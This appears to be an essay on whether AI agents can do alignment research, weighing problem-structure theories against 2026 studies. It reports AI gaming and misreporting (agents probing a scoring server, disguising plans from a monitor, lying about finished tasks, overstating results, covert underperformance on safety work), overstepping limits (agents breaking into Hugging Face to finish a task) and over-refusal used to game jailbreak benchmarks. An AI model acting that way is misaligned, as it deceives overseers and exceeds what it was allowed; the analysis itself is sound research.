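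Simon noticed the same habit in the AI research of his time. He thought problems look definite mostly because people confuse the idealised problem, which assumes a solver with unlimited power, with the actual problem a limited solver faces. Researchers usually studied the idealised problem and discussed only informally how well it approximated the actual one. He called this strategy defensible. It is less so when a company relies on the result to release a model, because the informal discussion is then the only check on whether the researchers solved the right problem.

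Rittel and Webber would add that rewriting a question doesn't change the situation it came from. Leech and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that precise enough versions of AI problems aren't wicked. Both positions are reasonable because they suit different decisions. An agent is given a particular statement of a question, so someone deciding whether an agent can do the work should classify that statement and name the agent. To decide how to use the agent's answer, a person has to return to the situation and ask whether the people it affects would accept the statement as a version of their problem.

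### Narrowing the question about scheming

D shows how much can change between the situation and the statement. A manager deciding whether to release a new model might first ask, "Will this model act against us?" Here "us" could mean the company, its customers or everyone, and "against" could refer to the model's aims or to the consequences of its actions. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have been doing what people wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged by consequences could call the same act misaligned. So even waiting to see what happened wouldn't settle the manager's question.

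The first narrowing turns this into question D, how likely it is that the model is scheming. This settles what counts as an answer and makes the question factual, whatever happens later. Researchers still lack an agreed list of evidence, a rule for weighing it and a safe test.

D no longer covers models that act against people's wishes without a hidden objective. Großmann describes the 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was otherwise impossible and its peers were already taking part. It was acting against its developers' wishes but, by its own account, was trying to finish the task they had given it. D also leaves out harm that arises when many systems interact, even if each is aligned.

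The second narrowed question is how often the model deceives its user in 1,000 fixed test situations. Once someone has recorded the replies and fixed a rule for marking them, exactly one rate is correct, and marking one reply wrongly changes the measured rate by only 0.1 percentage points. All three of Hadamard's conditions therefore hold for practical purposes. The test is safe, and it is also mechanical if a program can apply the marking rule. Bowkis and colleagues cite a measurement of this kind, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

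This version of the question no longer covers why the model deceives people or what it does in other situations. If the model deceives nobody in the 1,000 situations, its rate of deception in situations of the same kind is probably below 0.3%, because a model with a 0.3% rate would have only about a 5% chance of deceiving nobody in all 1,000. The result sets no limit on the rate in other kinds of situation, such as when the model has detected that nobody is watching.

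The third narrowing makes the measurement a target, and the question becomes which change in training would raise the model's score on this deception benchmark. An agent can propose a change, try it and see the result within hours, so the question is crisp and comes close to meeting all of Simon's requirements. But uniqueness fails again, because a higher score could come from a more honest model, from one that recognises the benchmark, or from one that avoids answering. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model's awareness of testing can make it look safer than it is.

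The final version of the question doesn't address whether the model is deceptive, and work on it can destroy evidence about whether it is. Suppose 10% of models are schemers, and that 50% of schemers and 95% of other models pass the benchmark. A model that passes then has about a 5.5% chance of being a schemer (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.855)), down from 10%. If developers train every model on the benchmark until 99% of both groups pass, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being a schemer.

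Narrowing can still be worthwhile, since a model that lies less on the benchmark may also lie less to its users. Bowkis and colleagues list three conditions for success on such a proxy to carry over to the real task. Good performance on the proxy must correlate with good performance on the real task, and both the correlation and the good performance must persist after deployment. They worry less about the two deployment conditions, because developers can keep training a model on data from its actual use. Establishing the correlation is difficult for the same reasons as D, so narrowing has moved that work from the agent to whoever interprets its score.

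An agent could also do some of the narrowing. Simon mentions a program he and Hayes had recently built that turned instructions for simple problems, written in ordinary English, into input for a problem solver. But he warns that a solver sees the world through the concepts it already has, so "the world as perceived is better structured than the raw world outside". An agent that had narrowed D to a benchmark might therefore not notice that it had left anything out.

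### Whether two people would classify alike

No published study seems to have measured how often people agree when they sort the same alignment questions by one of these schemes. The survey of policy experts on wicked problems comes closest, but it was about policy.

A reliability study would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two people each sort 100 questions, each calls 80 of them fuzzy, and they agree on 70. If they had each picked their 80 at random, they would have agreed on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. In this example, kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

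Published uses of "wicked" suggest that people would often disagree about which questions deserve the label. Leech and colleagues think aligning AI with human goals is a good candidate, largely because people will judge solutions by their own values. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives three reasons for using the label, and none of them is a conflict of values. Leech and colleagues also quote a 2022 review of 800 publications, according to which wicked problems, unlike tame ones, cross the boundaries between countries, policy areas, organisations and academic disciplines. That isn't one of Rittel and Webber's ten properties. Two careful people could label the same question differently just because they had learned different definitions.

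One person can classify the same project in more than one way. Pérez-Ortiz uses AI-based monitoring of wildlife as an example of a wicked problem, but in her diagnostic, anti-poaching cameras are not fully wicked because their effects are well understood and only the goals are in dispute. In her more detailed account of anti-poaching technology, she describes how better detection could drive poachers elsewhere or make them more violent, which makes the effects look much less certain. These judgements are compatible if she draws the boundary of the project in a different place each time. She says that every link to another system adds uncertainty and stakeholders.

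People would probably agree most about Hadamard's conditions if they all had the same written statement of the question, because a proof can settle whether several rewards fit the same behaviour. They would probably agree least about D and E, because each person has to fill in the missing parts of those questions. A good study would therefore give everyone the full statement of each question and name the solver.

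High agreement still wouldn't show that the labels were right, particularly for crisp tasks, which people identify partly by whether experts agree. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that light was supposed to travel through, without good evidence. Someone sorting questions in 1880 could have taken that agreement as a sign that the question of whether the aether existed was crisp. In 1887, Michelson and Morley looked for the aether's effect on the speed of light and didn't find it.

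## AI agents on questions with a fixed test

Simon's first requirement for a well-structured problem was a definite, mechanical test. In 2026 AI agents did well on several kinds of question that meet this requirement: a version of question A, ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had benchmarks, and open problems in mathematics. It is hard to tell how much having such a test contributed to these results, because the questions had other things in common too.

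### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a concrete version of question A, about learning from a weak teacher. The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. Training a student this small took under two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. The agents never had the correct labels. They sent their students' predictions to a separate server, which returned the performance gap recovered.

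Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 hours of agent time and roughly $18,000. One simple method trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and recovered 0.68. Another estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, corrected the labels accordingly, and recovered 0.78.

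The agents did better when each started from a different research direction, even a vague one such as using interpretability tools. Otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the methods work, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and tune their methods to the test questions. Results on tasks the agents hadn't optimised for are a better guide. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still double what the researchers' methods recovered there. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

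Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting one, which had scored 0.78. That method relies on the student model having fairly clear preferences before training, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these preferences too crudely. One trial of one method can't show that the agents' ideas fail on large models, but the result fits a pattern the researchers noticed elsewhere, in which the ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents were given.

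### What the score left out

Some agents raised the score without learning anything from the teacher, as in the mathematics example where Claude always picked the most common answer. In the coding task, where the student had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program and read off the result. Others got answers from the scoring server by changing a prediction and checking whether the score rose, which meant the new prediction was right. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between teacher and student, changing one prediction would move the student's accuracy by 0.1 points and the performance gap recovered by 0.005.

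None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours. The usual safeguard, a second set of questions from a different source, didn't catch all of them either. For example, if the most common answer is usually right in one set of mathematics problems, it may well be right in another.

Question A therefore has a less complete test than the table of classifications suggests. A program can calculate an exact score, but the score doesn't measure whether the student learned from the teacher, which the question also requires. People had to enforce this requirement by reading what the agents had done.

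### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

Chen and colleagues built more safeguards into their experiment. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output). For each failure, five Claude agents spent up to 48 hours looking for better ways to train a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip.

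The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore gets a score of zero, while one that closes 50% on each gets 50%, although their ordinary averages are the same.

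The agents knew which benchmarks counted, but they never saw the test questions and weren't told which further benchmark the researchers had kept back to test the results. A monitoring model read each method's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. This check was loose, since the winning models passed it despite getting worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points.

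On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced misbehaviour in automated audits in nearly every comparison.

For comparison with humans, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents had scored about 150 methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and point out that choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the winner's score.

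The inflation can be large. If every idea were useless and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of four ideas would still appear to gain about 5 points on average, and the best of 150 about 13. This inflation can't explain the success on the hidden benchmark, since nobody had used that benchmark to choose the top-ranked method, but it makes the margin over the researchers hard to interpret.

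The methods for deception suggest that revising an idea mattered more than having a different one. The best human idea and the agents' best method both train a model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether they contain a false statement or a true one, so that the model doesn't just learn to contradict people. In a separate test, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

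Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved disguising a forbidden plan from the monitor (some attempts did more than one). No cheating attempt became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

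### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that optimised only one benchmark. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others that the agents hadn't optimised, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model slightly worse on the second.

They repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but on the benchmarks they hadn't seen, the winners' average score barely differed from the untrained model's. Refusing more requests was an easy way to improve, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal had closed 80.1% of the distance, compared with 28.6% for those they accepted. The most extreme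 of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

This is probably because a single score has too many solutions. Suppose all the attacks in one benchmark contain the words "ignore your instructions". A model can pass by learning to distrust that phrase, or by learning not to take orders from documents. A second benchmark with differently worded attacks rules out the first solution, just as adding x₁ − x₂ = 0 to the earlier equation x₁ + x₂ = 2 leaves only (1, 1). Unlike these equations, several benchmarks together still won't determine one solution, but a method that improves scores on all of them is more likely to have changed the behaviour they all test.

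Several benchmarks can also stop being informative as scores rise. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking, on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5 on deception, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The scores on prompt injection were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods already achieved nearly all the benefit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they couldn't tell whether improvement had stopped or only slowed.

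An experiment on a much stronger model went better than the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of the company's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But the agent had been optimising for an audit of the same ten failures that the score measures, and a company also has to worry about failures outside the audit.

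### Open problems that a program can check

The research group Epoch AI collects mathematical problems that had no known solution when it chose them, but for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a grid in less than a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2^446,224 possible grids, so trying them in turn, as McCarthy's general method would, is hopeless.

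On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. Full solutions make up 63% of the 372 results and special cases another 27%, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). One paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, several weeks before Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

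djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes the best AI systems as now superhuman at solving open problems in mathematics. Within a few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which are often easy to check once someone has them. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%.

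About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. A Lean check covers only the statement written in the code, so someone still has to compare that statement with the problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how to do this for AI-written code. According to a passage from the post quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more.

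This comparison can be quick. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its theorem takes nine lines and uses the library's standard definition of the function, so a mathematician can read the statement and let the computer check the proof.

Somebody also has to write a definite statement of the problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom built a public list of Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). This fits Simon's view that people make well-structured problems out of ill-structured ones.

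A proof may also be only part of what mathematicians want, and Lean can't check whether anyone has understood it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, not just theorems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects people to find many uses for the ideas in the 372 results if mathematicians come to understand them, unless they leave that to AI models too.

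### Why the agents succeeded

The test can't fully explain the results in mathematics, because mathematicians could check proofs long before 2026 and the problems still stayed open. A better model made the search practical, although the problems and the test hadn't changed. This is what one would expect if Simon was right that a problem's structure depends on who is solving it.

The model also didn't need a finished Lean check to produce a good proof. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers had no Lean code, and by mid-November the company had withdrawn only three of the 722, all from that group. It had also repaired 14 papers within days of the release, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call normal in research mathematics.

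In the alignment experiments, feedback from the test seems to have mattered more. Progress was much slower when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance than when the agents developed ideas as results came in. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and these could be identified only by their scores.

But a solver needs the right moves as well as a good test. Chen and colleagues reran the search for sycophancy with restrictions on the training methods. The agents closed 26.4% of the distance to a perfect score when they could use any method. When they could only train the model to imitate example answers, they closed 4.5% if they could write the examples themselves and 6.0% if they had to use public ones. Adding a technique that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself raised the 4.5% to 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run on one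 failure. Still, the test was the same throughout, so the difference supports Simon's decision to make the available moves a separate requirement.

Practice on similar tasks is another possible explanation. Developers can use reinforcement learning on any task that a program can score, such as writing proofs or computer code, and this training would help explain why a model can often solve a problem without outside feedback. None of these experiments varied how the model was trained, so they can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of having a test for the question at hand. The two are hard to separate in any case, because this kind of practice requires a test. If practice matters most, agents should do well on some questions that have no test, as long as those questions resemble ones they have trained on.

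The agents could easily try many versions of an idea, which explains a good deal of their alignment results. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of experiments may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Most of the agents' ideas weren't new. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach that researchers had published in 2023.

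This explains less in mathematics. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. A model can try and abandon many approaches in that time, but choosing them at random wouldn't solve problems this hard. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer comments on the use of a trick he had developed, which replaces one geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that he says could hardly be further apart. The model's use of the trick resembles the role of memory in Simon's account of design,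 where a large memory supplies an idea that the problem statement doesn't mention.

Repeated attempts are also safer in mathematics than in the alignment experiments. Testing 150 training methods with a noisy score makes the winner look better than it is, but attempting 4,000 problems doesn't make any checked proof less reliable. The value of making many attempts therefore depends on how exact the test is.

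Finally, researchers chose questions that suited the agents, as Anthropic said of question A. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks that ran within about 30 minutes and on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, which left room to improve. These choices are sensible for a first experiment, but the results can't show how many alignment questions are equally suitable. Selection is a weaker explanation for the results in mathematics, because OpenAI's release covers most broad areas of the subject. But those areas share a standard for what counts as a proof, and many alignment questions have no comparable standard.

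Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of failure that their method doesn't cover. A failure that nobody has noticed yet has no benchmark, so an agent has nothing to optimise. Other failures may appear only after a model has been working on a task for days. Those could have a definite test, but if each trial took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to test 150 methods once each.

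## AI agents on open-ended research

Much research begins before anyone has a test. Someone has to choose an idea, decide what evidence would support it, and notice when an approach has failed. If the older categories predict what agents can do, agents should struggle more when these decisions are left to them. Simon expected machines to cope with such work eventually, so his scale predicts that it will be harder for them but not impossible. The studies published in 2026 only partly fit this prediction.

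### Two unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the answers weren't yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other called for a detector that warns when a model's incoming data no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and time on rented chips to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. The paper on personas got a 2 and the one on the detector got a 1, both clear rejections.

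The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration on personas but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the detector, rejected them all within 14 hours, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

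The lack of a definite test explains only part of this. The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. So they had a verdict on their work but couldn't think of a better approach, which in Simon's terms is a shortage of moves. This reading assumes that the AI reviewers could have recognised a good paper, which is unknown because both papers were bad.

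Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to make a better story. The agents gave up attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. They failed because of poor judgement, which the graders could easily see.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. A second attempt at the detector by GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, had many of the same faults, although that agent used its whole budget in about two days. Newer models may do better.

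### Inventing a method and meeting a colleague's standard

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), from Epoch AI, describes a task with a measurable goal but no set method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human-invented one they hadn't seen. Both failed, and their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent one themselves.

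Simon's scale, which classifies a problem by whether a solver can represent every move it might need, fits this task better than a classification based only on how people check the answer. The gain was a number, so the second classification would have suggested that the models would do well, but a new training method may require a move that nobody has described. Whether it does becomes clear mostly in hindsight. Beforehand, a person couldn't easily have said whether a clever combination of known methods would be enough.

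In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could make the other weaknesses worse, because an agent with no outside test must judge for itself when to stop.

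### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which ideas are worth pursuing, before any experiments are run. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, on subjects such as the attacks a scheming model might use against the systems that monitor it. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident. The model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

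The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first, picked it an estimated 77% of the time.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would still have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5 showed some signs of real ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. It must therefore have done much worse on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same prompt. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to.

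Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, although they were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. This benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably, since each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Like the figure for models, the 77% figure for people needs careful interpretation, since it applies only to pairs that the researchers running the study selected partly because somebody felt sure which proposal was better. On the other pairs, there was little agreement for even a perfect judge of proposals to match. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance.

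Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why people disagreed. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. Another 21% came from giving different weights to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success, and 17% came from one person misreading the text. A wickedness rating that treats knowledge and values separately would distinguish the first two kinds of disagreement, and an experiment could settle only the first.

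A model that matched the researchers perfectly would have shown only that its judgments agreed with theirs. It would not have shown that those judgments were good, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) instead scored choices by their results. They wrote eight AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not hide poor choices of experiment. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip. They also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and used the best expert's attempt as the standard.

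If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model takes 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months.

Nobody had told Opus 5.5 which experiments to run, so leaving the method open doesn't stop agents in general. But the problems had a definite measure of success, and Jaffe and Sherburn had deliberately made them easy to verify. On half of the problems, they also hid the scoring rule and the practice scores from the models, which comes close to an experiment on Simon's first requirement. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

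Without the measure, each model therefore seems to have lost about half of its efficiency or slightly more. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantaged the models, because the experts who set the standard could see their scores.

Without the measure, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its tests often predicted the true score badly. Both were doing what Simon's architect does when he supplies requirements the client never mentioned, and Opus 5.0, the stronger model, did it better. They still had an advantage over a researcher with an open question, because a correct scoring rule existed and their tests only had to approximate it.

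The models also stayed close to what was already known. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions, it found none with a component missing from the published literature. The experts' solutions had no such component either. Most of them combined published techniques, and 8% changed one. This may explain why a model could beat the experts here when other models had failed at Epoch AI's task, where the goal was to match a new method. Working for 40 hours on one chip may also leave little room for anyone to invent something new.

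The experts were still better at telling real gains from noise. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between runs of the same experiment, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start. Even with a fixed test, somebody has to judge which differences in the score are real.

### Messy tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test of Simon's scale. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The paper measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It also rates many of its tasks for "messiness", with one point for each of 16 features. Several features correspond to one of Simon's requirements going unmet. For example, a task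 got a point if nobody had stated the scoring rule, if the surroundings changed by themselves, or if the solver had to seek out information. Another feature, the possibility of irreversible mistakes, is closer to Rittel and Webber's account of wicked problems.

Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But models improved over time at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. Simon would have expected both findings, since structure affected performance but there was no sign of a barrier to progress on messier tasks.

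The tasks weren't very messy, though. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that they average about 3.7 points out of 16 for messiness, and rate their own *TasteVal* problems at 7.5. The total counts every feature equally. By that measure alone, one would have expected models to do poorly on *TasteVal*, but Jaffe and Sherburn say the messy features their problems lack are among the most important in advanced research. For example, their problems have a clean measure of progress.

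Like *TasteVal*, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* gives reason to doubt that a simple list of features predicts much. It describes a search through METR's records for properties that explain why agents are far better at some tasks than at others. The search found little support for any of the explanations tested. The write-up attributes this mostly to the method and the data, so the result is only weak evidence against the categories.

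METR published measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. One such task was to design a new evaluation of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people.

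Models were improving on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can meet that standard and still not be one the staff would use.

Data from inside AI companies gives a more pessimistic picture. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data about their own work to time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

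Lack of structure is only one possible reason for this gap. Real work may depend on a company's private code, or on things employees know but have never written down. Simon's fourth requirement covers such missing knowledge, but a company could supply much of it without making the goal any clearer. Newsroom America also notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference between real tasks and METR's.

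None of the categories covers an agent that can do the work but holds back. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work when people framed a task as safety research, and did not disclose this.

### Useful, correct and known to be correct

When people argue about whether an agent "can work on" a question, some may mean that it can produce something useful, others something correct, and others something that people can know is correct. An output can meet one of these standards without meeting all three, and each classification is more relevant to some of the standards than to others.

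Useful work can contain mistakes or leave the question unanswered. The graders who rejected the two agents' papers still found some minor results relevant. One was that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly, which could interest anyone studying emergent misalignment. Simon's scale mostly concerns usefulness, because a problem's place on it depends on whether a solver can represent the problem, find relevant information and search with the resources it has. An agent that can do this might list 20 ways an honesty test could fail. Even if five were wrong, the list would help someone working on question D, how likely the next model is to be scheming.

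Hadamard's conditions bear on whether an answer can be correct. An agent working on an ill-posed question may return an answer that passes every test but isn't the one the researcher wanted. It may also reason carefully from slightly wrong data and reach an answer that is far from correct.

When values conflict, an answer to question E, about whose values an AI system should act on, may be right by one party's standards and wrong by another's. An agent can still be useful to both parties.

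Whether people can know an answer is correct depends on how they can check it, so the properties that matter most here are crispness and the lack of a final test that Rittel and Webber described. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Reviewers who reject 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones will accept 6 wrong answers and 63 right ones, so about 91% of what they accept is right. If the reviewers can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, only about 70% of what they accept is right, however strict they are. A laboratory could rely on the agent's work much more in the first case, even though the agent is equally good in both.

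The 2026 studies differed in whether they measured correctness, usefulness or both. *TasteVal* scores measure something close to correctness, because they come from test data that the model never saw. METR's staff judged whether an evaluation was useful. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues considered both, and could do so confidently because they had spent months on the same questions. Few people reviewing an agent's safety research will have that advantage, since the agent is usually meant to answer a question that nobody has worked on yet.

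### A fair test of the categories

None of these studies set out to test whether the older categories predict success. The open-ended questions also differed from the crisp ones in other ways. Human authors had spent months on the questions about personas and the detector, whereas the experts in *TasteVal* had 40 hours of computing. Agents have probably also had more training on tasks that a program can score. Any of these differences could produce a pattern that looks like an effect of structure.

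A fair test would have people classify the questions before any agent attempted them. They would need each question's full wording and the agent's name, but should not be told how agents had done on similar questions. They should rate each condition separately, such as whether there is a definite test for an answer or whether the parties agree on the goal. At least two people should rate every question independently, since a category they can't apply consistently won't predict much. The questions should come from unpublished work, so that the answers aren't already available to the agents.

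The researchers would then match questions that differ in one condition but are equally hard for people. Matching them by the time people need is difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, though difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Two questions that both take successful experts ten hours could therefore differ greatly in difficulty if most people give up on one. Researchers should match the share of people who succeed as well as the time they take.

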